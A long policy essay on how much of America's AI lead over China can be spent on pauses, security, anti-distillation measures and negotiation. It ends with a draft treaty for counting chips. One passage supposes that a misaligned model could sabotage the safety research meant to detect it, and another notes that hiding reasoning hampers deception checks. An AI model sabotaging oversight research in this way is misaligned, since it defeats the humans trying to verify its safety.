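Most safety legislation doesn't stop research. In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten how much such rules would reduce a country's AI lead at the compute, model and application levels.

At the model level, the main American bills of the time required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Two nonprofits that run similar tests have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander allowed $25 million for a company doing the work itself. That is at most a thousandth of the cost of training a future model, which would be at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told Alexander that delay and complexity would bring the total to around 1%. Stricter rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%.

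A 2% increase in cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in the size of training runs to about 9.8-fold, a loss of eight days at 2.5-fold annual growth in compute. Alexander's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a government could pass many such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% of the original cost would double the cost of training and halve the advantage to fivefold, a loss of about nine months. A country should therefore add up the costs of its rules instead of judging each rule alone.

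The amounts are much larger for compute. Alexander compares the cost of safety rules with IFP's projections of new compute for 2026. In those projections, the American advantage in new compute would fall from 31 to 1 to 10 to 1 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about 2 to 1 if Washington allowed exports of advanced chips. The advantage in total compute would change more slowly, but the loss would still far exceed the cost of testing models.

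Alexander worries more about rules on AI applications, such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to carry out yearly impact assessments and offer appeals. A company spending billions on training can easily absorb a fixed compliance cost, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. Such rules reduce the deployment lead, and nobody has a good way to measure that loss in compute or months.

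Alexander's estimate doesn't cover a pause or the waiting periods Amodei now proposes, since it predates them and concerns much lighter rules. But it shows that "safety regulation" is too broad a category for deciding whether a country's lead is large enough to allow it. Testing a model shortens the lead by days, a three-month halt shortens it by up to three months, and selling chips to the rival could shorten it by more than either.

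### What the time is worth

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Amodei compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The AI Futures Project similarly expects time to be most valuable late in development, when the risks are higher and the models are good enough to help with safety research. A country with a lead of only a few months may therefore do better to save most of it for that stage. But if it waits, the government might change its mind, or recognise the critical stage only after it has passed.

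The benefit of a slowdown also depends on what companies do with the freed compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Neither reduction requires delaying capabilities, and each is within one percentage point of the reduction from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

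If Gan is right, a country could get much of the safety benefit by giving up some deployment while keeping its entire capability gap. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the result depends on how readily compute turns into knowledge about safety, which requires people who know which experiments to run. If a safety team can use only 5% of its lab's chips productively, giving it 25% will leave most of that share idle or doing work of little value.

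Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers and 900 people who make models more capable. A three-month pause gives the safety team 25 researcher-years before the next model arrives. If the lab also moves 300 of the others to safety work, the same pause provides 100 researcher-years without using up any more of the lead. The gain would be smaller in practice, since the newcomers would need time to learn the subject and the best problems may already have someone working on them.

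If the 900 instead spend the three months planning experiments to run after the pause, the lab will quickly recover some of the lost capability progress, and safety will gain only the original 25 researcher-years. AI agents could eventually do much of the safety work, and AI Futures Project suggests that a waiting period could exempt this work. A new model would then study safety before it was allowed to improve its successor. But someone would still have to check its findings, because a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to detect it.

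## Which leads security protects

Good security preserves part of a national lead by stopping rivals from taking the leader's models and methods. Security takes months or years to build, and a country that is ahead can use some of its lead to do that work. Anthropic's six-week training delay is an attempt to make time for security. A plan that needs both a lead and good security is fragile, because a theft in the second month of a delay also takes away the time meant for the rest of the work.

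### What a rival gains from each kind of loss

| What leaks | What the leader loses | How fast | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The capability gap | Days | Compute, researchers and most know-how |
| Algorithmic secrets | The lead in know-how, then part of the capability gap | Days for the know-how, about three months for a model that uses it | Compute and researchers |
| Outputs used for distillation | Part of the capability gap | Weeks to months | Compute, researchers and most know-how |
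| A departing researcher | That person's future work, and sole possession of what they know | Months, as the person settles in | Compute and weights |

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model almost at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements: chips to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. It cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running it. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions, so stolen weights are dangerous even in the hands of a group not competing for a lead. But the thief's chips limit how many copies it can run, so with a ninth of America's compute, China could run about a ninth as many.

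A stolen method takes longer to use than a stolen model but can stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that some methods are worth more than any single model because they improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For example, a rival that had learned how to train models on human feedback before the technique was published could have made all its later models much more useful. The thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to apply a method, though it could also sell the method to someone who has them. A method may stay valuable for years, or for only a few weeks if another lab soon finds it.

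If a rival copied all the leader's methods, the leader would lose roughly six weeks of a seven-month capability gap, and only after the rival had trained a new model. In the know-how section's estimate, a seven-month gap means 4.9 times the effective compute, made up of 3.5 times the training compute and 1.4 times the efficiency. Copying the methods would remove the efficiency advantage and reduce the ratio to 3.5, or 5.6 months. A rival with good unpublished ideas of its own could even end up ahead in know-how, since it would then have both sets of ideas.

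Departing researchers take with them knowledge that is current when they leave and gradually becomes outdated. Security can do little to prevent this. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even unskilled adversaries could easily exploit weaknesses involving staff. Staff can also reveal an important idea in casual conversation.

### A complete theft, worked through

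Suppose China copies all the weights and methods of the leading American lab. The seven-month capability gap falls to zero, but the United States still has nine times as much compute as China, and its leading lab still has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If the American lab's research is 1.9 times as fast and nothing more leaks, it gains 0.9 months of lead every month and restores the gap in about eight months (7 / 0.9).

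Stealing the weights alone would give China less, because it would have the finished model but would have to build the next one with its own methods. If China couldn't improve the stolen model at all, the American lab would pull ahead at its full speed of 1.9, and the gap would return to seven months after 7 / 1.9, or 3.7 months. China could probably improve the model somewhat, learn a few methods from it and use it to speed up research, so the gap would take between four and eight months to return to seven.

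| What China copies | Gap after the theft | Time until the gap is seven months again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, once | 0 | 4 to 8 months |
| Weights and methods, once | 0 | 8 months |
| Weights and methods, every six months | 0, rising to 5.4 months before the next theft | Never |
| Weights and methods, continuously | 0 | Never |

The eight-month figure could be too low or too high. If ideas get harder to find, as in the formula from the section on how far the leads can drift apart, research alone would take about a year to restore the gap. But the American lab can train its next model with 3.5 times as much compute, which gives it a 5.6-month lead even when both labs know the same methods, so much of the gap could return with the next large model.

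If leaks continue, a larger compute lead doesn't help, because the rival receives each improvement as soon as the leader makes it. A government that discovers a theft should therefore find and stop the leak before it spends more on research.

### How secure the labs are

The usual scale for lab security comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level describes the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

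| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND calls for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

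Weights are easier to protect than methods because they are large files that a lab can keep on a few servers. For example, if a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the building, copying them out would take 200 days. The same limit would not protect a method that can be described in three sentences. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would interfere too much with normal work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend.

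*Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that labs don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident suggests that even SL3 has gaps in practice.

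Progress on security seems slow. An earlier assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was at one time the only company aiming to protect its weights from states, and it didn't appear to be on track.

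If the five-year estimate is right, the American lead is too short to put top-level security in place. Using the whole seven-month lead would cover less than an eighth of the time needed, and Anthropic's six weeks would cover about 2%. A short delay is still useful for quicker steps, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. Secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take much longer, so a lab that may need them has to start while still training models at full speed.

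### What Washington and the labs did about distillation

Even a lab at SL5 could lose capabilities through distillation, in which competitors train their models on the answers it sells. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in chip controls and large-scale distillation. The company thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping the distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls this distillation "industrial-scale fraud" and wants the government to treat it as industrial espionage. The committee acknowledges using "steal" in a broad sense, because existing law doesn't clearly cover some of the conduct.

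The most detailed accusation is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

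The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers could also get altered answers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. If its detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the company will degrade its answers to 900 distillers' accounts and about 5,000 honest ones. Companies would need a very accurate detector, or a way for customers to appeal.

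In October, Anthropic introduced its own safeguards. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. By the middle of that month, the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The November rule on remote access then restricted their supply of chips. The safeguards and chip controls support each other, since *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that wider distillation could weaken the effect of the controls.

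There are early signs that safeguards against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip rule had only just taken effect, so it probably contributed little to the delay, though it could push the release into 2027.

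Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. With a year between releases, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add three months to Moonshot's average gap behind the frontier, even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before. The forecast does not cover distillation.

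Z.AI attributes its recent progress to design and says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models about three to four times its size.

### How much distillation explains

The advisory's details cast some doubt on the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, months before those models, so their outputs could have gone only into later updates. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out just over five weeks after Fable 5 became public, which is long enough to improve a nearly finished model but not to train one from scratch.

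DeepSeek's costs, like MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on experiments, suggest that it did much more than copy. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek said the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

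Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves several-fold on compute allows a rough check of Anthropic's forecast. If the saving is threefold and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, distillation is worth ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years, or five months. Without distillation, a seven-month gap would become 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's range. One of the larger savings on record comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. A sixfold saving would be worth eight months and bring the gap to 15. For the gap to reach 24 months, chip controls would have to add most of the remaining nine.

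Distillation is therefore probably important, but it supplements Chinese research more than it replaces it. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports stricter controls, has reasons to emphasise distillation, as do the American agencies.

### Whether an unprotected lead is illusory

Parrack calls an unprotected American lead illusory, which fits the capability gap and the lead in know-how but not the lead in compute. After the complete theft in the example, the United States could still run nine times as many copies of the stolen model as China, and it could rebuild the capability gap once the leak was closed.

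Labs with roughly SL3 security have kept a measurable capability lead over China for years, which suggests that either no one has stolen everything or the thieves couldn't make full use of it. This evidence has a serious weakness, because a government that had stolen a frontier model might use it secretly for espionage or weapons research, and public benchmarks would still show a gap of several months.

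For a planner, the difference matters most during a pause. A country that would otherwise end a three-month pause four months ahead would end it three months behind if a rival stole its best model on the first day and kept improving it at the rival's usual pace. The country's compute lead would help it recover but wouldn't protect it during the pause. A plan for a long pause should therefore estimate what happens if the gap falls to zero partway through.

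### What secrecy costs

The strictest protections would change how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' top level of protection for methods includes isolated buildings, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. Labs would also have to divide their knowledge into compartments, and no one could have access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Dividing knowledge this way is particularly hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

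A modest loss of speed can greatly delay a lab's recovery from a theft. If these rules slowed an American lab's research by 20%, from 1.9 times China's speed to 1.52, the lab would need 7 / 0.52, or more than 13 months, to restore a seven-month gap after a complete theft, instead of eight. If the rules slowed it by 47%, it would be no faster than its Chinese rival. The 20% loss is still worth accepting if it ends a continuing leak, since the gap would otherwise never reopen. If important secrets kept leaking despite the rules, they would slow the lab without making it safer.

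Vetting could also drive researchers away. In the earlier example, the leader employed 60 top researchers, 25 of them citizens of the rival. A rule that barred those 25 from sensitive work would prevent some leaks but cause a much larger loss of talent. The leader would have 35 researchers left, and if the other 25 all went home, the rival's total would rise from 30 to 55.

These drawbacks are a good reason to protect weights more strictly than methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. Most employees can work with a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it, so strict protection disrupts research less when it applies to weights than when it applies to methods. Protecting weights also prevents the fastest way of losing a lead. By the estimate above, a rival with every method but no weights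 would still be more than five months behind.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a lab's models are safe. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. The pacing plan, however, calls for embedded evaluators, and Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with them. A lab can restrict access to its weights and still work with evaluators if they test models inside the lab and through secure interfaces, but publishing the results is harder. Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, readers have to take much of it on trust.

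Anti-distillation measures have a similar drawback. If a company hides more of its models' reasoning from customers to keep rivals from copying it, independent researchers also lose a way to look for signs of deception. A company could give approved researchers fuller access, but it would then decide who gets to examine its models.

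## Which lead gives negotiating leverage

A country has leverage over a rival when it can offer or withhold something the rival wants, and can reverse that choice later. Reversibility matters because an agreement on AI would have to last for years. If the United States handed over everything it had to offer at the start, China would have little reason to keep its side of the bargain afterward.

| What the United States could offer or withhold | Does China want it? | Can the United States take it back? |
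|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Its companies do | Yes, within hours |
| Sold chips | Its companies do, its government less so | No, but it can stop future sales |
| Know-how | Yes | No |
| Visas and jobs for researchers | Not much | Slowly |
| Use of American models | Yes, partly to train on their answers | Yes, except for what developers have already learned |
| A slower pace of American research | Probably | Yes |

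### Testing each dimension

Remote access gives the most leverage, because the owner of a data centre can end a rental almost immediately. Pilz and Khan's projections imply that Chinese companies rent about a quarter of the compute they use. The November rule threatens many of these rentals, but the Commerce Department can still grant licences, so Washington could offer licences in exchange for concessions. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This gap in the controls could be useful in negotiations, because American officials could inspect or shut down the chips in those data centres more easily than any others that China uses.

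Chips that China has already bought give much less leverage, since Washington can only threaten to stop future shipments. That threat is still serious while China's stock of chips is growing quickly. If China expected its stock to grow 2.5-fold in a year and half of the new chips were American, a ban would leave it with 30% less compute than expected at the end of the year.

The Chinese government may not want American chips as much as Chinese companies do. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed them, and Rhodium Group describes the government as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. Smuggling and rentals show strong demand from companies, but any agreement would be with the government.

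Know-how is a poor source of negotiating leverage because nobody can take back a training method once Chinese engineers have learned it. The United States might still want to share ways of testing models for dangerous behaviour, since an accident in China could harm Americans too, but it couldn't threaten to withdraw them later.

Researchers give the United States little bargaining power for a different reason. Beijing might dislike an offer of more American visas, because they would draw talent out of China, and might welcome a threat to cut visas, because that would send some of it home.

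Deployment gives influence mainly over third countries. American developers don't officially offer their leading models in China, so Washington has few services to cut off there. A bank in Indonesia that runs on an American cloud is much more exposed to a cutoff. China also gains influence from the popularity of its open models, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

It is harder to judge how much leverage the capability gap gives. A rival that is seven months behind might accept limits to stop the leader from getting further ahead, or it might race harder, especially if it thinks the winner will gain a permanent advantage. The early nuclear age is a discouraging precedent. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and sped up its own programme. The two countries first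 agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. One case can't settle the question, and there seems to be no good way to test it for AI.

A leader can offer to slow down. If American research runs at 1.9 times China's speed, a promise to match China's pace gives up as much as 0.9 months of additional lead for every month it lasts. China would gain nothing from the promise if the two countries already worked at the same speed. The value of the offer therefore comes mostly from the compute that makes American research faster, even though the headlines are about the size of the lead.

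### Deny chips or sell them

American policymakers and companies disagree about how to use the compute lead. Some want to deny China chips to keep the gap wide. Others want to sell or rent chips to China to keep it dependent, so that Washington has something to withhold later.

Anthropic and many China hawks favour denial, according to Rhodium Group. They want to use the compute lead before AI can fully automate AI research, and they think the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. CSIS describes export controls and building more compute at home and with allies as two halves of one strategy. Feith expects Nvidia's best chips to be up to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, compared with five to eight times now, and notes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR still trails Nvidia's 2022 H100.

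Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known supporter of keeping China dependent on American chips. He and his allies argue that tighter controls waste the chance to do this and push China to build its own chips sooner. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, adds that American chipmakers need foreign revenue to pay for their next products because the home market is too small. The government has partly followed this advice with the H200 licences. The Cipher Brief describes the approach as conditional sales to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a share of the revenue. It also reports critics' reply that American companies may be financing the technology meant to replace theirs.

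Both sides stand to gain from their own advice. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys chips in the same tight market. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion from the restrictions on the H20. The big American cloud companies would gain if dependence meant that Chinese customers had to rent compute from them.

ITIF's historical evidence supports either strategy. In 2019 the Taiwanese company TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip, and American controls have since forced Huawei to find a manufacturer at home. China now has a domestic supply of chips that the United States can't shut off, but it is small and the chips are years behind, as supporters of denial wanted.

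### The price of offering chips

We can use the two Rhodium Group scenarios from the section on how far the leads can drift apart to estimate roughly what a country would give up by offering chips in a negotiation.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud providers, and the American lead in 2027 is 7 to 1. In the other scenario, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, and the lead that year is 12 to 1.

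The table compares the two scenarios in 2030. The estimate of time lost assumes compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The final column assumes the American total is the same in both scenarios.

| Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2030 if the US rents out chips | Ratio in 2030 under strict controls | Cost of the offer | Share of China's compute that exists only because of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
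| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 16 months of compute lead | 71% |
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 7 months | 40% |

The offer gives the United States the most leverage when the United States also gives up the most by making it. If China's own chip industry does badly, Chinese companies depend on American chips for most of their compute, and a threat to cut them off would be very powerful. But in that case the United States could have had a 17-to-1 lead by keeping its chips to itself. If China's industry does well, the United States gives up less than half as much by making the offer, and China can more easily do without it.

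The case for dependence is much stronger if selling chips to China keeps its chip industry small. Suppose Chinese production would grow quickly under strict controls but slowly if China could rent American chips. The ratio in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 either way, so the United States would lose nothing by renting out its chips and could threaten to cut off access.

The two strategies depend mainly on this point, and the evidence is mostly against Huang's side. Rhodium expects Beijing to continue pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington does. Controls on chipmaking equipment also limit Chinese production in the same way whether or not Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips. Rentals might still reduce Huawei's sales somewhat, which would leave it less money for research.

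An offer of chips gives little leverage if China can get the same chips without it. A company that can smuggle chips, or rent them from an obscure provider in Malaysia, doesn't have to accept American terms. Rhodium therefore treats closing these routes as a precondition for both strategies. A government that wants to bargain with chips has to start with many of the same enforcement measures as one that wants to deny them.

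Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two. Washington fears Chinese retaliation, and the people with influence over Trump keep changing. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November and was back by early December. A muddled path is particularly bad for leverage, because China has to believe both that the United States will cut off its chip supply if China breaks a deal and that the supply will continue if it doesn't.

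### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access. The meeting, their third of the year, lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to Rhodium, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also the American official promoting AI talks with China, so he was well placed to trade one for the other.

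The two leaders laid the groundwork for those talks when they met in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

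Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific summit during which the Shenzhen meeting took place. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told the other leaders AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

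The clearest AI result came from Bessent the next day, when he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). So they discussed AI risks, but the announced results include no limit on training runs or research, and no exchange of chips for such a limit.

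A lead gives a government useful leverage only if it wants an agreement. In Shenzhen, the United States had the larger lead and resisted regulation, and Trump had given that lead as his reason in September. A lead can therefore make an agreement less likely, because the country that is ahead may decide it has more to lose from limits than from the risks. Xi's position was easier to take because China, in second place, would lose less from limits on frontier AI. He may still be sincere, but China's willingness to accept inspections of its own data centres would be a better test.

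The United States and China will have some chances to bargain in the next few months. Ng reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Data centres with Chinese customers have until mid-February to get licences under the new rule. Washington could grant, refuse or delay those licences depending on what China does.

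### What China can withhold

China has leverage of its own, above all in minerals. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the United States and its allies at each layer of the AI industry. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. It rates the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud services, and the two sides level in models.

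Critical minerals pass the same test as chips, because American industry needs them and China can stop exports and resume them later. In October 2025, China announced broad licence requirements for exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It then suspended the requirements for a year as part of a truce in which the United States also suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

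Energy is much less useful to China as a threat. American data centres don't run on Chinese electricity, so cheap power helps China build its own compute without giving it anything to withhold.

Like a chip ban, a mineral ban loses its force over time. If American manufacturers have six months of stock and new refineries take three years to build, the ban starts to hurt after six months and stops working after three years. Threatening a ban also encourages the other side to start building refineries. China would therefore gain most from a short ban, or from only threatening one.

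Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that, after the remote-access rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. If Beijing answered with a mineral ban, Washington might have to relax its chip controls just to get the minerals back, using up its best offer without getting any limit on AI. A planner estimating American leverage should subtract what China could do in return.

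### Checking a deal by counting chips

Compute also matters in negotiations because each side can check how much of it the other has and what the other uses it for. Chips come from a few factories, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a great deal of power, so they are harder to hide than know-how, which engineers can carry in their heads.

The most detailed proposal built on this fact is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft sets these limits on training:

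| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 operations | Free |

The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1's training run, which used about four times the maximum compute. Training at the limit of 10^24 operations takes only about 320 H100s for three months, so both countries could easily reach it, and the American compute lead would no longer help in training better models. That lead would still let the United States run more copies of existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American technological lead.

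Governments would enforce the limits by finding existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, and by tracking new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need almost five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers developed reliable on-chip monitoring devices.

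This kind of verification relies on counting chips, so it would work just as well if neither country were ahead. The American position in the supply chain does help, since American companies design most of the chips and allied factories make them. If China produced most of its own, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Supporters of the dependence strategy rarely mention that it would make verification easier, because chips in American data centres are already easy to count. Denial would also help, by leaving fewer Chinese chips to find.

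#### Hidden sites

A country could evade the limit by hiding chips, though larger training runs would be harder to hide. A run the size of the one for xAI's Grok 4 would use 500 times the permitted maximum compute and need about 250 megawatts of power, so intelligence agencies would probably notice the site. But 800 H100s could do ten times the permitted maximum in a year on little more than a megawatt, and a site that small could pass for an ordinary office building.

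Current estimates of how many AI chips China has are far too rough for a treaty. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for eight training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips would not solve this, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the total.

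Trade records can narrow the range. Nanos and colleagues found that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so much of the difference is servers that reached China through other countries. Shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia are valued at $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests expensive AI servers. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, so this method can show that many chips went missing but not where they are now.

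Inspectors monitoring a data centre's power use or data traffic could also easily confuse training with ordinary use, because a model in trial-and-error training generates text just as it does for customers. This is one reason the draft relies on physical access.

#### Better algorithms

Efficiency gains are the more serious problem because they weaken every limit expressed in operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would match the Grok 4 run after 5.7 years. At the sixfold rate used earlier for the capability gap, it would take 3.5 years. After two and a half years at the threefold rate, or about a year and a half at the sixfold rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single H100 to give the same assurance, and governments would be trying to monitor individual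 computers.

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Steady gains would give governments time to lower the limits, but a jump could make those limits obsolete before anyone noticed.

For this reason the draft also bans research into better general-purpose algorithms. A ban on large experiments would slow this research but not stop it, because some important methods took very little compute to develop. The draft's checks on research are much weaker than its checks on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and suggest interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the runs the agreement allows.

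Suppose 10,000 people have the relevant skills and 50 of them work on a secret project. If inspectors interview 200 people at random each year, they have about a 63% chance of meeting at least one of the 50. That person might lie, and a government running such a project could keep its staff off the list that inspectors draw from. A year of interviews that turn up nothing is therefore only weak evidence that no secret project exists, whereas counting chips gives at least a rough upper limit on what a rival can do.

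#### Getting from here to there

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to it, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are steps of this kind. Neither requires counting chips, so they don't show whether the two governments would accept a count, which is the hard part. A joint count of the chips at one data centre in each country would be a better test, and would reveal little about either country's methods.

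The agreement would also need other countries, because a deal between only the United States and China would leave the next-best developer free to continue. Scher and colleagues think that developer could reach the frontier in a couple of years. They suggest offering participating countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and countries that refuse could face sanctions. Both the United States and China have some influence over third countries, which would help persuade them to join.

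If the agreement collapsed, the side with more compute would have the advantage. The draft leaves existing chips in place, so either country could expel the inspectors and quickly restart large training runs. With nine times as many chips, the United States could immediately run more experiments and larger models. China might therefore ask for a cut in the American stock before signing, or for the right to build up its own. Scher and colleagues discuss dismantling the chips and the factories instead. This would make cheating much slower, since rebuilding could take a decade or more, but it would also switch off AI services people already use.

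## Checking a plan for measures that rest on the same lead

A country might have enough lead for a pause, a security programme or a negotiation separately, but not for all three together if they depend on the same few months. Someone judging a plan can check for this by listing how many months each measure needs and adding up those that rely on the same lead.

### The procedure

1. List every safety measure in the plan, including any that its authors only imply. "We will then negotiate" counts as a measure.
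2. Beside each measure, write which dimension of the lead it needs, how much of it, and when.
3. Add up the demands on each dimension and compare the total with what the country has.
4. Take away one dimension at a time and see which measures still work.

The third step needs some care, because some measures use up a lead while others only need it to exist. A pause uses up the capability gap. Talks might need a gap of at least three months, but holding them doesn't shrink it, so other measures can rely on the same three months. The lead is like a bank account with a minimum balance:

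lead needed = total spent so far + largest minimum still required

The country has to meet this condition at every stage of the plan.

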